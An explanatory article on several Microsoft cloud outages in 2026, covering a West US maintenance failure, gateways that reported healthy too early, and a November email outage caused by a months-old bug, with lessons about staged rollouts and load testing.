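On 23 July, Microsoft's West US region lost its outside connections for five hours during maintenance. Cooter (2026), in *Microsoft’s Californian outage*, reports that staff had checked that one of two redundant paths would stay open. The automated system then isolated more devices than the check had covered and removed routes that the region needed. Repeating the check on the final list of devices just before the work began would probably have prevented the outage.

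When the pause described earlier on updates to a group of network gateways expired on 30 September, many updates resumed at once. Microsoft says the gateways reported themselves healthy before they had restored their settings, so the rollout moved on to the backup gateways too early and some customers lost both their main and backup gateways. Eleven months earlier, Front Door's servers had also reported success too soon. Microsoft fixed that problem within weeks, but it doesn't expect to fix the gateways' health checks until March 2027.

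The largest outage began on 12 November and cut off millions of people from their email. A fault in a July update caused it. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update had gone through a staged rollout over several weeks and then run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft had tested it under heavy load, but only on older, weaker servers. The fault made processes wait for one another, and the delays were worse on production servers because they had more processor cores competing for the same resource.

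It caused an outage only when several conditions coincided. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, had moved onto the same servers, nearly 14% of capacity was out of service, and American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that the servers should have handled this combination. As some servers failed, their traffic moved to the others, until more than 80% had stopped responding.

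A longer pause between stages would have helped little. If the necessary conditions occur on one day in 100, a week's pause has about a 7% chance of including such a day. A load test on the same kind of server as in production could have created them deliberately. Microsoft's fault-injection drills at Front Door take this approach, and the November outage is a strong argument for extending it to other services.

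The recovery also exposed a limit of staged rollouts. Restored servers failed again as soon as waiting users reconnected, so a small first group would have failed too. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), Microsoft applied its fix to half a region or more at a time, and service returned almost 18 hours after the outage began. An emergency plan for an overloaded service therefore needs either a way to hold back traffic while engineers test the fix on a few servers, or permission to start with a much larger group than usual.
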